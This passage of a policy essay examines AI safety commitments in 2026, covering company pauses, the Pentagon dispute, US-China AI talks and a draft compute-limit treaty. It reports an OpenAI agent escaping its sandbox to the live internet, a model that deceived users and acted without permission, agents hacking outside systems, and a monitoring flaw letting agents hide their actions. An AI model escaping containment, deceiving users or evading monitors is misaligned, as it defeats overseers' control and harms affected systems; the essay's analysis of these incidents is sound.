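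| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader uses its lead for safety. But Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against even one careless competitor, the situation the hesitation argument describes. Both promises to delay also require strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which those companies have little reason to share. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included the competitor appendix.

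In exchange for giving up a promise to act, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outside experts review some of these reports publicly. It also publishes a plan for improving safety, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments".

One can defend the change on the grounds that a promise a company would break in a crisis protects nobody, and that withdrawing it openly is more honest. But Anthropic gave up the promise before competition had really tested it. The company conceded that the situation it feared, in which careful companies pause and careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen.

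The law may also push companies towards modest promises. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53 and other AI laws. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. The threat of a fine makes promises more reliable, but it also gives a company's lawyers good reason to prefer promises that are easy to keep.

### The Pentagon and the two limits

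The same week Anthropic published its new policy, it was refusing to give up two other commitments. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it didn't allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth wanted the right to "any lawful use", as his January strategy required.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that no supplier should have a veto in the middle of an operation. This is a strong argument for democratic control. Amodei answered that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could reveal about people by combining data the government can legally buy.

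Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified work. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits, though OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law.

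Anthropic kept its limits at the risk of losing its government business. But the Pentagon found another supplier the same day, so a limit that only one company insists on may not change what a military does. The government also tried to stop its own agencies from using some of the best American models, which fits poorly with the administration's view of the race with China.

### OpenAI stops twice

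OpenAI then slowed its model development, which Anthropic had stopped promising to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited the July attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking capabilities.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its security and monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold after the pause. It said the new security standards had added great cost and delay to its research. Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity being monitored. When the system reports a likely serious breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

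OpenAI had promised in its framework to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. By 18 August it had allowed some training of Astra under its strictest controls, while much of the other work remained paused. This is consistent with the framework's wording, but the commitment is weakened because OpenAI both writes the standard and decides when it has met that standard.

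The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. In its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, OpenAI had assumed that the agent could not do this. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It decided never to resume training the model involved. The rest of the work restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of its own agents to attack the repaired system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

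Around the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had deceived users about its actions more often than its predecessor had, and it had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised OpenAI for cancelling the release and for being open about it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that its new requirements slow down releases.

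These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the racing model, in which no company can risk stopping while its competitors continue. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear edge at the time. If so, OpenAI paused while it was behind. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the August effort was genuine, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

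But the pauses were short, and both followed an accident. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful, since an agent that breaks into other companies' computers can lead to lawsuits. Altman described cancelling the release as the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Competition can encourage caution when customers notice the fault, but it does much less to prevent dangers that customers never see or that fall on other people.

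### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei's essay of September 2026 was an attempt to solve the problem that Anthropic had described in February, that one company's restraint achieves little. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
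2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. The second step needs government support because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported slowing down, but Trump rejected the idea, and without the government's help the companies could do little to slow down together.

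In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for a law:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to test the models and submit to audits.
- Embedded evaluators would work inside them.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would pace progress at the frontier as a whole.

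He said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China. So he accepts much of the argument that hesitation loses the race, but thinks the American lead leaves some room for caution.

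He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment is much weaker than the 2023 one because it has no threshold or test, and nobody outside the company could tell when it applied.

### What embedded evaluators can see

By October, six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were working inside Anthropic. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements of limited scope with four outside organisations.

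An earlier trial at OpenAI suggests that such access is useful. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified this.

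Evaluators inside a company can verify a pause, which outsiders can't do by watching product releases. But they need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

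The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the communications. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good purpose. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, evaluators will learn less if staff come to think they could be fired for speaking candidly with them.

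### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company is to set up four layers of control:

| Layer | Task |
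|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour, and ensure that they do not hack other systems |
| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes problems |

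Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting without signing. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and say it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

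The accord strengthens testing but leaves out the other parts of a conditional commitment. It sets no danger threshold, and the only response it requires is to fix problems. An auditor could confirm that every control works as intended while the company develops a model too dangerous to build. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so companies could pick lenient auditors.

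Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This fairly describes what the accord says about speed, but the government that had told officials in January 2025 to undo Biden's safety rules was now asking companies to accept outside audits. The accord includes a weak form of Amodei's first step, and its plan to agree on standards covers part of his second, but it sets no limit on the rate of progress.

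### Does a race to the top work?

Amodei responds to the fear that competition erodes safety by arguing that it can also improve it. In what he calls the "race to the top", a company adopts a careful practice and shows that it is compatible with commercial success. The practice attracts good staff, customers and favourable press, so competitors copy it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

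Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because researchers are scarce and valuable, but the evidence is his own account of private conversations.

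The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that have done so. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But governments had also encouraged companies to publish, so competition for staff was not the only cause.

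But weaker promises can spread too. OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards in April 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if others did not in February 2026, and Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework took competitors' weak protections into account. There is no evidence that they copied one another on this point, and all three may have faced the same pressure. It is also easier to copy a report or an evaluation method than a decision to leave a valuable model unreleased, so the race to the top probably works best for precautions that cause little delay.

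Amodei admits that the strategy has a built-in tension, because a leading company has more power to get others to raise their standards but also speeds up the field by being ahead. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

Mowshowitz proposed a test of whether one company's restraint could lead to another's. Since OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was ahead, he thought Anthropic should release only a small model and hold back new top models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Anthropic introduced two new top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, about a week before OpenAI released its next Astra.

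Other critics suspect commercial motives, particularly ahead of a share listing. A shared limit on the pace of development would help whichever company was ahead when it took effect, and warnings about a product's power can also serve as advertising. Vance's warning about regulatory capture applies to compulsory audits too. But a company about to sell shares usually promises investors fast growth, and Amodei was asking for limits on the source of that growth. He was also angering a president who had already tried to ban his products from government.

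A law could reduce the suspicion by exempting small developers and letting someone outside the companies make the decisions about speed. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and that these third parties spare smaller companies unnecessary work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. If the three companies run it, it would do little to answer the critics unless outsiders had real power in it.

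### Which commitments held

Anthropic kept its two limits on military use when the government threatened its business. OpenAI halted work on its best models after both accidents, even though it had a competitor clause and strong competitors. Anthropic also gave outside evaluators access, as it had promised. Each of these actions had a known or limited downside, and none required a competitor to do the same.

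Anthropic's promise to stop alone for as long as safety required did not hold. Such a pause could last years, while competitors took the company's customers and staff. OpenAI still has a written promise to halt a Critical model, but so far it has faced only a partial test, measured in weeks. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, which is far longer than any pause a company has made on its own.

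## Can the United States and China slow down together?

Neither government has publicly proposed a joint slowdown, and Chinese leaders have never had to accept or refuse an American offer of one. Even so, Bessent states the third premise of the hesitation argument, that rivals will not slow down if we do, as a fact about China. The two governments have so far agreed on ways to communicate and on human control of weapons, and both remain free to develop AI as fast as they can.

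### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader said how he would show the other that his forces were complying.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Gong's *U.S., China agree to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Later that month, in Washington, the presidents formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

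Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress, and that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to others. Before the summit, he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi's statement that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control was friendlier, but it was not an offer to slow down.

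Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the assembled leaders that AI had "some bad elements" but that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked Trump to work with China against AI's safety risks. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

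| Meeting | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side could check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a government dialogue on AI | What it would cover |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
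| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Which decisions, how much human involvement, and how either side could check |

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in two different ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If a general approved an air campaign and an AI system then picked a thousand targets by itself, that would satisfy the second version but violate the first. The difference matters because human involvement in choosing targets was one of the limits the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic.

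### How China reads the American debate

Four days after Amodei called for pacing, the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The article quoted several Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and his American opponents both wanted to preserve American dominance. In their view, officials who refuse to slow down want to stay ahead by moving faster, while companies that call for a slowdown want to stay ahead by holding China back.

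Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that companies want everyone else to slow down when it gets harder to stay ahead, and predicted that none would slow down itself. The prediction was wrong about OpenAI, which had paused some training in August and paused much more four days after the article appeared. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. In Qi's article, neither discusses whether AI could escape human control.

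Commentators in a Party newspaper are weak evidence of what Xi thinks. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was also critical at first, warning against "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition". But two weeks later he called the new dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He also wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which Trump's remarks in Shenzhen ruled out.

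Amodei had made the Chinese suspicion plausible. In the same essay in which he called for pacing, he asked the American government to tighten its chip controls and crack down on distillation. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request to slow down while the United States made it harder for China to speed up again. If such an agreement held, China would stay in second place, and if it collapsed, China would have fewer chips to help it catch up. The American government then issued its new limits on renting computing power abroad three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and two Chinese ministries objected.

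Amodei's defenders can answer that the first two steps of his plan would bind companies in democratic countries, so American companies would slow down before anyone asked China to. They can add that chip controls protect the lead that allows those companies to slow down. Bessent gives a different reason for staying ahead. He says attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that America's lead is the best defence against them.

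A country can also restrict trade with a rival while negotiating with it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s and 1980s. But the Soviets could build missiles without American parts, so those restrictions did not determine how many they had. Chip controls directly reduce China's access to computing power, which an AI agreement would probably limit too, so China would have good reason to ask for the controls to be part of the agreement.

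### Choosing a limit

An agreement to slow down needs a limit that both sides can state in advance. People mostly fear what AI systems can do, but a limit on ability is hard to write into a treaty because a developer could train a model to do badly on the official test. A limit on training compute is much easier to define.

The type of limit also affects which country gains. The United States would lose its lead if both countries had the same ceiling, but would keep it for as long as the agreement lasted if both slowed down by the same proportion. China has a similar problem with nuclear weapons. It has always rejected three-way talks on reducing them because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

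### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a halt rather than a slowdown. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building more capable general AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

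The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is strict enough to rule out training DeepSeek-R1, which was released ten months before the proposal and took about four times the permitted number of operations.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to find nearly all the world's AI chips. They would trace sales, look for unusual electricity use, encourage whistleblowers and demand inspections at short notice. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at the monitored sites would have physical access to the chips and would check whether owners were training new models or only running existing ones.

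A country that hid H100 chips could get roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second from each one under good conditions.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

A thousand hidden chips would be enough to break the rule within two weeks. Getting far beyond it would take something like 100,000 chips running for months, which would be much easier to notice because they would use as much electricity as a small city. A violation small enough to be hard to detect would therefore gain the violator little.

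This reassuring result holds only if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years and could be done without approval. Home computers might eventually be enough to train it.

The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think this ban would be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

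A country that broke the treaty would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and travel bans, and if those failed, other countries could disrupt its projects. This might work against a small country, but it would work much less well against the United States or China, which would both sit on the council in charge. If one of them cheated, the other's main options would be to start racing again or to attempt sabotage. Either threat deters cheating only if the other side finds out early, and the treaty would leave both countries with enough chips to start again quickly. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips, which might give the world a decade's warning, but they wanted people to keep access to today's AI.

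Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would go without useful new AI abilities, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments would gain surveillance powers they could abuse. The United States would also give up its lead, which is what the hesitation argument warns against. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thought the chance was 0.1 per cent would probably not accept them.

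China also has reason to object because its companies would have to declare their smuggled chips to inspectors from the country that banned the sale. An agreement would probably have to include an amnesty.

Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before AI could do much of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI now does a good deal of that research, so a treaty signed today would need more intrusive inspections than the one they drafted.

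Pacing would give up fewer benefits than a halt. But the third step of Amodei's plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, would require many of the same inspections as a halt, and the two countries would also have to agree on how fast the limit should rise. They also could not pace development alone for long. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

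### A treaty that held and one that did not

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, under the treaty's counting rules. Both sides met the limits on time, in 2001. They exchanged lists of their weapons, inspected each other's bases and promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. For years, American monitors outside a Russian missile factory checked what came out.

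The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run it, later said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped their own programme, and without inspections the United States could not prove that it had.

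A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a missile base, and only a few companies can make the chips it needs, so inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. The work inside a data centre is harder to inspect because, as in a biology laboratory, the same equipment can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one. A thief can also copy a finished model onto a few hard drives.

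Cheating may also have worse consequences. Fifty hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between countries that had thousands, but a single hidden AI project might if AI can rapidly improve itself. People who expect such an intelligence explosion therefore need much stricter inspections than START provided, and they also expect to have the least time to arrange them. The START negotiations took nine years. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in that time.

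Inspectors would also have to enter private companies that hold valuable trade secrets and serve millions of customers. Nuclear arms control itself is in poor condition. New START, the last of the START treaties, expired in February 2026, and when Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date.

### Cooperation without a slowdown

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thinks more modest talks are easier for Trump to approve because Trump is confident in the American lead. Even Scher and colleagues would start with trust-building measures, long before any limit on training.

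The incident channel is the most advanced of these. OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government website. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if such agents broke into important Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. A quick call would help, and would not require either country to slow down. But the caller would need evidence, because a government that had attacked deliberately could also blame a runaway agent. The other side would also have to answer, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call.

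The two governments could also share methods for testing AI models. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Americans would gain from better Chinese tests, because Chinese developers cannot recall open-weight models once they are released. If a test showed that a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, both governments would want to know before the developer published it. But a good test of hacking ability can also teach a rival how to hack, so the two sides would probably share more about biology than about cyberattacks.

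Some limits on military uses of AI depend less on trust than others. The Lima agreement is almost impossible to verify, because neither country can inspect the software in the other's nuclear command centre. But each government has reason to keep humans in control whatever the other does, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake.

The side that lets AI act without waiting for human approval may win on the battlefield, which gives both countries a reason to cheat on any agreement to slow down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. American and Chinese officers could work through such scenarios together without revealing their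 models or giving up chips.
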